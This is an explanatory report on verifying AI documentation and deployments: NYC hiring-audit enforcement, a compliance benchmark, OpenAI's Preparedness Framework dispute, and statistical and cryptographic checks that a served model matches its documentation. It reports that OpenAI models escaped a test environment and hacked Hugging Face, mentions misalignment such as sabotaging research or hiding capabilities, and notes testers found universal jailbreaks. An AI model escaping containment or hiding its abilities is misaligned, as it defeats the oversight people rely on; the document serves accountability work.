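New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the best record so far of how a documentation rule for AI works in practice. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have needed a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

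The audits measure how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

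US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with that law by publishing the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) found that few employers had published audit reports or notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

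These counts do not establish that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. An employer with no audit on its website might also have no such tool, or might have put the audit where nobody could find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others are breaking the law, and the paper's title is its term for this situation.

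Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results, because a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. The published figures are consistent with this account, since no more than 4% of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, whereas the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. The researchers could not prove that employers had withheld unfavourable audits.

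### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the low share in *Null Compliance*, because one audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one of them is low.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Auditors calculate the ratios without them, although the law requires auditors to state how many people they left out.

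Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants gave no details. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected them all, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. In the example above, 20 people of unknown sex could put the women's selection rate anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1.

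On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the data had little to do with the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores would be roughly equal for every group, however biased the tool was. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring.

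The first three steps of a document review would have caught many of these faults. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. The law also requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. Without a version number, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a ratio had changed between 2023 and 2024 because of differences in the tool or in the applicants.

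### How the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller reported on New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

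Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits itself. The Comptroller's staff found these problems largely by reading documents that the department had already read, so a careful paper check can find much more than a careless one.

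Reading these audits carefully could not have revealed which employers had published none. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. To find other violations, the department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

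The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

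The opacity of the models caused little of this. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from two counts per group without knowing how the model works. Full access to the weights would not have revealed which employers had a covered tool, or the race of an applicant who had not stated it. The failures came mostly from letting employers decide whether the law covered them and from data that nobody had collected, and the city's superficial checks made them worse. Commercial secrecy did play a part, since most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or software. An auditor could still detect a low ratio without that access, but would find it harder to explain.

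These problems have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that every audit state the tool's version number. Lawmakers could also require every employer that uses hiring software to declare it, even if the employer considers itself exempt, so that officials know whose exemption to question.

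### Convincing documents for systems that do not exist

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes depends on the file being true. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) built *AIReg-Bench* to measure how well language models can assess compliance with the AI Act. They produced 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems because hardly any real documentation was public.

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model from 2025. It first invented systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. It then wrote a plan for how each system would comply with or breach the Act, taking one article at a time. Finally, it wrote the excerpt that a provider might hand to an assessor. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations. In early trials with short prompts, the violations had been too obvious to be realistic.

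Three members of a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large European company might submit. The median rating was 4 out of 5. The experiment did not test whether reviewers could tell fictional files from real ones. Each excerpt also dealt with a single article, so a complete file with signed logs would be harder to fake. But models have improved a great deal since, and a dishonest company would find faking a file easier because it would have a real product to describe.

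The same reviewers rated how likely each system was to comply with the relevant article, and they agreed only moderately. One reviewer gave an excerpt about a credit-scoring system a 1, while the other two gave it a 5. So reviewers can disagree about whether a described system is legal even when they all take the description as true.

Marino and colleagues then had ten language models rate the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median human rating on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, rated 54% of them above the human median. Automated review is attractive because a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost about €7,500 per system, according to estimates the paper cites. But automated review, like human review, only assesses whether a system would comply if the document were true. Marino and colleagues also warn that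 developers could tailor their documents to get a good rating from the model. A regulator could sensibly use such a model to find missing items and contradictions in hundreds of files, and spend the time saved on checking test records.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People can disagree about what a document commits a company to do, even when nobody alleges that it contains invented facts. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would have violated state law.

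These safeguards protect against misalignment, where a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them whenever a company uses a model with High cybersecurity ability widely among its own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, confirms that OpenAI was using the model internally. OpenAI also acknowledges there that it monitored this use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

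OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that the model had such autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

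Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong forum post, gives each side some support. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity ability, but adds "probably". An outsider could therefore reach The Midas Project's reading ten months before the dispute, though the "probably" suggests that the wording was unclear even to a careful reader who wasn't arguing for either side.

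OpenAI's factual claim is open to question even on its own reading of the framework. The company admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on staff judgement and substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It also reports there that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. A reviewer checking for contradictions should ask how that fits with a lack of long-range autonomy. There may be a good answer, because the testers were experts who may have guided the work, and OpenAI does not specify in the system card how long or how independently a model must work to reach the threshold.

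California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation in February. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The incident involved models newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law in February.

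Several experts also argued in July that the models had reached the framework's higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston thought the models had probably reached that level but conceded that the wording was open to dispute, since the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones in the incident may not qualify.

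Both disputes would have been narrower if OpenAI had written its thresholds as testable claims. For example, it could have defined long-range autonomy as completing, without human help, at least half of a named set of tasks that take a skilled person a week. Critics could still have called that threshold too high, but they could have checked whether a model had reached it.

### Liability and the choice of tests

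The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published a framework and a system card that outsiders could compare. A company that puts a statement in writing gives regulators something to hold it to, whether under SB 53 or older laws. Texas, for example, reached a settlement with the healthcare company Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about the accuracy of its AI.

Liability of this kind gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, argue that the framework's wording does not commit OpenAI to any particular practice for reducing risk. If so, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken it. Johnston made a related point about SB 53, which lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. A regulator can counter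 vague wording by asking for testable versions of the most important statements before release, when the company does not yet know which of them will cause it trouble.

Specific statements can also be false in ways that matter. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI in August, complaining that the company had not confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was actually secure or isolated. Someone could have checked that claim before the escape by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

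Documents also help regulators decide what to test. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI says that its simulated computer networks had no active defenders to detect and stop the model. An outside tester could add some. OpenAI also reports that hired testers found six "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably got dangerous requests past the software meant to block them, and says it will fix them. A regulator can ask for the six jailbreaks and try them on the public product a few months later. If they still work, either the fix failed or the public product doesn't include it.

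## Confirming from its answers that the system in use is the one documented

Even if a developer's file is complete, consistent and backed by test records, a regulator still has to check whether the model described in the file is the one the public is using. The easiest way to start is to open an ordinary account, send the service prompts and study the responses. The developer does not have to agree to this or even know about it.

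### What a remote user can see

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the company's software usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the user does not see, and sometimes search results. It then sends everything to one of many servers. The server runs a copy of the model's weights, stored at a certain numerical precision, and picks each token according to settings such as the temperature. A filter may then block or replace the answer. The user receives only text and perhaps a model name, which is just a label the company attaches.

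In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of AI services. They describe the interface as the customer's only way to observe what the provider actually served. They found that none of the seven groups of standards and regulations they examined addresses, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the promised model.

The text alone rarely shows whether worse answers come from a changed system or from random sampling. A company can save money, for example, by compressing the model's weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their memory use to about a quarter and usually changes the model's behaviour a little.

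Openly available models also reach the public through hosting companies that did not develop them. The company that wrote the documentation may then have no control over the servers.

### Four mismatches and how people found them

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, explained the difference by pointing out that the announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer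 that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The experimental version of Llama 4 wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked second on LMArena, while the standard version ranked 32nd when the site added it. Meta had disclosed the difference in three words, so a reviewer would have found the problem by asking which version had earned the score, but not by looking only for false statements.

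Anthropic's case involved the right models on faulty servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
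- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English could contain Thai characters.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The error could make the software drop the most probable token.

Users noticed the degradation before Anthropic did, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Documentation of the weights could have been accurate throughout the degradation.

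The third mismatch concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's comparison of outside vendors' versions of the model with a reference version. Some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity on rough statistics about how the model calls other software tools. Such a score does not identify the cause, which could be compression, a bug or a different way of formatting conversations.

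In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five services offering another open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Formatting probably explained much of the differences they found from the reference. Two of the services that differed used an older conversation template with an older system prompt. A vendor can therefore run the right weights and still offer a different system from the documented one.

The most recent case is unresolved. McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, about 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), one of Claude's answers gave voter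 registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the developer interface, through which programmers build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web interface. If Anthropic is right, part of the test measured a system that ordinary voters do not use. If Claude had done well on the developer interface, probably nobody would have asked whether the public chatbot was the same system.

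### Comparing two sets of answers

Because even an unchanged model varies from run to run, a checker has to compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this, which works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from the service, and ten more from a reference copy, a trusted copy of the documented model that the checker can run. Use the same settings for both.
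3. Take two continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where their tokens match. Repeat this for every pair.
4. Add the average number of matches between two reference answers to the average between two service answers. Then subtract twice the average between a reference answer and a service answer.
5. Mix the two sets, divide them again at random and recalculate. After many repetitions, flag the service if its real figure is higher than at least 95% of the random ones.

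Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions, two answers from the service also match at 12, and one answer from each matches at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, pairs with one answer from each would also match at about 12 positions, and the result would be close to zero.

The power of such a test is the probability that it flags a service that does differ. With ten samples per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that hide a statistical watermark in their text. The test did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of the swaps between closely related Llama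 models.

It also detected brief retraining more than half the time, even when the retraining used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A regulator may therefore be able to detect that a company has retrained its model without guessing what the retraining was for.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 of the services. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The size of a service's difference from Meta's weights was only moderately related to its difference in accuracy on coding problems, so the flagged services were not necessarily worse.

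*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the same method. The test's power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate at which it would flag an unchanged service. The paper also reports large distances between services running the same model, and concludes that differences in serving software can cause false results. A regulator should therefore first try the test on its own set-up, using one copy of the model it knows is unaltered and another it has deliberately compressed.

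Checking answers can also miss rare faults. Anthropic's first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests. An audit of 250 requests would have hit it twice on average and, if it affected requests at random, would have missed it about 13% of the time. Even if the audit did hit it, two odd answers in 250 would hardly change the average.

For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistic to the tools that a model chooses. The checker gives the agent standard situations and records which tool it picks in each. If a hosting company has swapped the model, the new one may, for example, search the web where the documented one would open a file.

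### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100, one model might return 42 most of the time and another 73. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these differences to identify models from single-word answers, which are very cheap to collect.

Bruckner put ten such tasks, including a coin flip and a favourite colour, to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times. The most common answer typically made up 71% of the total. For each combination, Bruckner compared two models' answer frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. The average over all combinations is the distance between the two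 models' fingerprints. Collecting the answers cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

To use this as a check, the regulator takes one fingerprint from a deployment it trusts and another from the service, and rejects the service if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold means accepting fewer substitutes but rejecting more honest services. At the threshold where these two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 questions, they were 10.6%.

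An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. If 10 of 1,000 services had swapped their models, the check would flag about nine of them, along with about 72 honest ones. Matching a model to itself was also easy in the experiment, because Bruckner compared two halves of the answers it had given during the same collection. Differences between hosting companies could make honest services look more suspicious.

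Bruckner found that in 10 of 34 cases where two companies offered nominally the same model, the fingerprints were as far apart as those of different models. One flagship model sold under a company's own brand had a fingerprint indistinguishable from that of an openly available Qwen model. These findings give a regulator leads to investigate, but the fingerprints do not show why two services differ or match.

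A dishonest company would find it difficult to recognise the test questions and send only those to the documented model, because the questions are ordinary and a checker can rephrase them endlessly. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a direct one-word answer, so Bruckner had to exclude models that always write out hidden reasoning first.

### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

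The methods above treat sampling as noise. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method removes most of that noise by using the same random numbers as the service. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A checker who has the weights, the seed and the sampling procedure can therefore work out which token the service should have picked at each step.

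Many serving programs pick a token by giving each candidate a score from the model, adding a random number multiplied by the temperature, and taking the highest total. The checker feeds the prompt and the service's answer into the reference copy, calculates these totals, and measures how far the service's token fell short at each position:

δ = (*ℓ*<sub>ref</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>ref</sub>) − (*ℓ*<sub>service</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>service</sub>)

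Here *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number for that token, and *T* is the temperature. The label "ref" marks the token the reference copy would pick, and "service" marks the one the service returned. The checker takes all the scores from the reference copy. If both tokens are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three candidates for the next word:

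| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total | δ if the service returned this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| have | 1.50 | 0.69 | 2.19 | 0.01 |
| need | −1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.90 |

The reference copy outputs "know". If the service returned "have", a tiny rounding difference on another chip could explain the mismatch, because the totals for the two words differ by only 0.01. If it returned "need", rounding would have had to shift the totals by 1.90, which is very unlikely, so the service may have used different weights, a different temperature or a different prompt.

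Even so, one large gap proves little. Karvonen and colleagues measured gaps of about 1.9 or more at roughly one token in 10,000 with the correct version of Llama 3.1 8B, and at least ten times as often with a 4-bit version. The checker therefore caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with the range found for set-ups known to be correct.

In most of the correct set-ups, over 98% of the service's tokens matched the reference copy's. But 4-bit versions also matched on 92–93% of tokens, so the size of the gaps matters as well as their number. For Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with a score of 0.9993. The score is the probability that a batch of text from the altered model has a larger average gap than a batch from the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers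 counted only false-alarm rates below 1%, the score was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.0 at 1,000. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Results were weaker when the checker and the service used different equipment. When Qwen3-30B ran on an older type of GPU than the checker's, the match rate fell to 97%. With different serving software, it fell to 95%, and the average gap was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for a 4-bit version on the checker's own type of GPU. A checker using only the average could have mistaken that honest service for a compressed one. The researchers left this software out of their main results. Even without it, the average gap over 10,000 tokens did not reveal an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when several honest set-ups were pooled. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase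 on matching equipment.

Token-DiFR is also harder to cheat than a method that looks only at overall statistics. A checker without the seed can calculate the average probability the reference copy assigns to the service's tokens, but a company could compress its model and then adjust the temperature until that average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

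At temperature zero, the checker does not need the seed, because the model's sampling uses no random numbers. This makes spot checks of open models possible today, without the host's help. But a dishonest host could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero, which ordinary users rarely make. Checking normal traffic requires the host to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it samples.

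Activation-DiFR, a companion method, compares activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each position, instead of tokens. The provider uses a random matrix to condense each position's activations into a few numbers and sends them with the answer. The checker condenses the reference copy's activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two short lists. Because activations differ even where the tokens agree, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with a score above 0.999. The method also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting scheme.

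Activation-DiFR does not establish how the service chose its words. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards and send valid fingerprints. The provider would save no money, since it would still have to run the correct model, but it could hide tampering with the answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

### Why access to the weights matters more than a better test

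All of these methods compare the service with something else, and they differ in what the checker has to obtain:

| Method | What the checker compares with | What the provider must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A reference copy, or past samples | Ordinary access | Can miss compression and rare faults |
| Single-token fingerprints | A deployment the checker trusts | Ordinary access, with hidden reasoning off | Too many errors to prove a swap |
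| Token-DiFR | A reference copy | Seed and sampling procedure, except at temperature zero | Less sensitive across different equipment |
| Activation-DiFR | A reference copy | Condensed activations with each answer | Leaves the choice of tokens unchecked |

Anyone with enough computing power can make a reference copy of an open model such as Llama or Kimi K2. The makers of the leading closed models keep the weights secret, so an outsider has no copy on which to replay the models' answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot check such a service unless the checker has the weights, a limit that a more sensitive test would not remove.

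Without the weights, the regulator has two substitutes. It can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, but this assumes that the developer's service runs the documented model, which is what the regulator needs to establish when the developer is under investigation. It can also save samples from the service and compare later answers with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can detect a change but not a mismatch that existed from the start. If a company tested one model and launched another, the first samples would come from the wrong one.

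Past samples are much more useful if they come from the system that the developer tested. An evaluator who examines a model before release could save several thousand answers, along with the prompts and settings, and later compare them with answers from the public service. This costs almost nothing and does not require the company to hand over the model's weights. But it works only if the evaluator has the samples before any dispute arises. Even then, the company can object that it has legitimately updated the model since.

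A legal right to the weights would therefore help a regulator more than a better statistical test. The European Commission has this right for general-purpose models, but the AI Act gives officials and assessors more limited access to the weights of high-risk systems. California's SB 53 gives officials no access.

The weights alone are not enough to reproduce a service. The regulator should also ask for:

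- the system prompt, the conversation template and any other text that the product adds
- the numerical precision, serving software and types of chip
- the sampling procedure and settings, and a way to set the seed
- the filters that can block or change an answer.

If the regulator leaves out a hidden instruction, for example, the reference copy will answer a different prompt from the one the service received. The replay will then show large gaps even if the weights are correct.

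The regulator also has to confirm that the developer supplied the weights it documented. Otherwise a company could hand over the weights of its public model and pass the comparison, even though it had run the documented tests on a different model. To check, the regulator can rerun some of those tests on the reference copy and see whether the results match those in the file, allowing for normal variation.

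The regulator could limit the risk of theft by running the weights on an isolated machine at the developer's premises, as long as the regulator's staff control the machine and choose the prompts. Cryptographic and hardware-based proofs may eventually reduce the need for even this access.

### When to repeat the check

A successful comparison applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test and to the interface the checker used. Regulators should repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the weights, precision, serving software, hardware, system prompt, filters or default settings, and whenever the product becomes available through a new interface or hosting company. If the developer has documented the change, the regulator should update the reference copy first. Otherwise the test will flag an authorised update as a mismatch.

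Small product changes can also make the system in use differ from the one documented. In early 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. The changes did not affect the company's developer interface, so a regulator who tested only that interface would have missed them. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

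Checking only after announced updates would still miss accidents. A routine traffic change made Anthropic's 2025 routing bug much worse, and no company would think to report such a change to a regulator. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. A regulator could do something similar on a small scale by sending unannounced tests at irregular intervals, from ordinary accounts where possible.

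A model equality test costs less than a dollar per audit, so a regulator could afford to run one on each service every day. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, daily testing would flag an unchanged service three or four times a year. The regulator should therefore repeat the test on fresh answers before asking the company to explain a difference.

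## Proof from the provider of which model was run

A regulator that cannot obtain a model's weights has no reference copy, so comparing answers can show little more than that a service has changed. The provider could instead supply hard-to-fake evidence that the documented model produced an answer. Gambling regulators have long used a simple version of this approach for slot machines, which are random by design.

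### How regulators check a slot machine

Playing a slot machine for an afternoon reveals little about whether it is fair, because even a fair machine can pay out nothing for a long time. Regulators therefore examine the software. Before a new machine reaches a casino, its maker submits the software to a testing laboratory run by the regulator or an approved company.

The laboratory calculates the payout, the share of all stakes that the machine returns in the long run, by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a $1 game pays $4 with probability 1/10 and $50 with probability 1/100. Its payout is (4 × 1/10) + (50 × 1/100) = 0.90, or 90%. Nevada's Regulation 14 sets a minimum of 75%. The laboratory also examines the random number generator and tests its output. In Nevada, the output must pass a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurs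 with how often it should.

After approving the program, the laboratory records its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. Inspectors can then visit a casino, compute the hash of the installed program and compare it with the recorded one. If the hashes match, the machine contains the approved program, and the inspectors do not have to test it by playing. This is structural verification, checking how a system is built and run instead of relying on statements about it or samples of its behaviour.

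The method still depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who checked gambling software for Nevada's regulator, secretly modified machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence.

Hashes work just as well for AI. A file of a trillion weights has a hash like any other file, and random sampling does not matter, because the weights stay the same however much the answers vary. But two features of slot machine regulation do not carry over:

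- **The payout formula.** A laboratory can calculate a slot machine's long-run behaviour from its program. Nobody can calculate from a chatbot's weights how often it will give dangerous advice, so approving the weights means much less.
- **Inspectors on the premises.** A slot machine stands in a casino that inspectors can enter. A chatbot may run on thousands of servers in several countries, and the hash of a file on a server's disk does not establish that the server used that file to answer a particular question.

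### Replacing disclosure with a commitment and a proof

The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to check automated decisions without visiting the premises or publishing the program. It argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Publication can reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, and readers cannot tell whether the published code made the decisions.

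Their proposal relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The publisher cannot change the contents later, and nobody else can read them until the publisher opens it. A tax authority that uses software to choose whom to audit could apply the idea as follows:

1. Before making any decisions, the authority publishes a commitment to its selection rule.
2. For each taxpayer, it publishes commitments to the data it used and to the result.
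3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a computation was done as claimed without revealing the secret inputs. Here the proof demonstrates that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result.
4. The taxpayer checks the proof. In a dispute, a court can order the authority to open the envelope and can be sure of seeing the rule that the authority really used.

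The method also works for random decisions. The authority commits to a seed for its random numbers in advance and combines it with a number it does not control, so it cannot keep redrawing until it likes the outcome. One of the article's examples is the US lottery for immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a programming error had caused the lottery to select mostly people who applied in the first two days.

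Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. They recognise that such a rule can still be unfair. But their scheme would give a regulator much of what a casino inspector gets from a hash, and it also links each decision to the rule.

A provider can publish a cryptographic commitment to a language model's weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then use special hardware or mathematics to prove that an answer came from those weights.

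### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a signed report, produced by hardware, of which software was loaded on a machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The owner of the server cannot read the enclave's memory or change its program unnoticed. Attestation works in four steps:

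1. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it loads.
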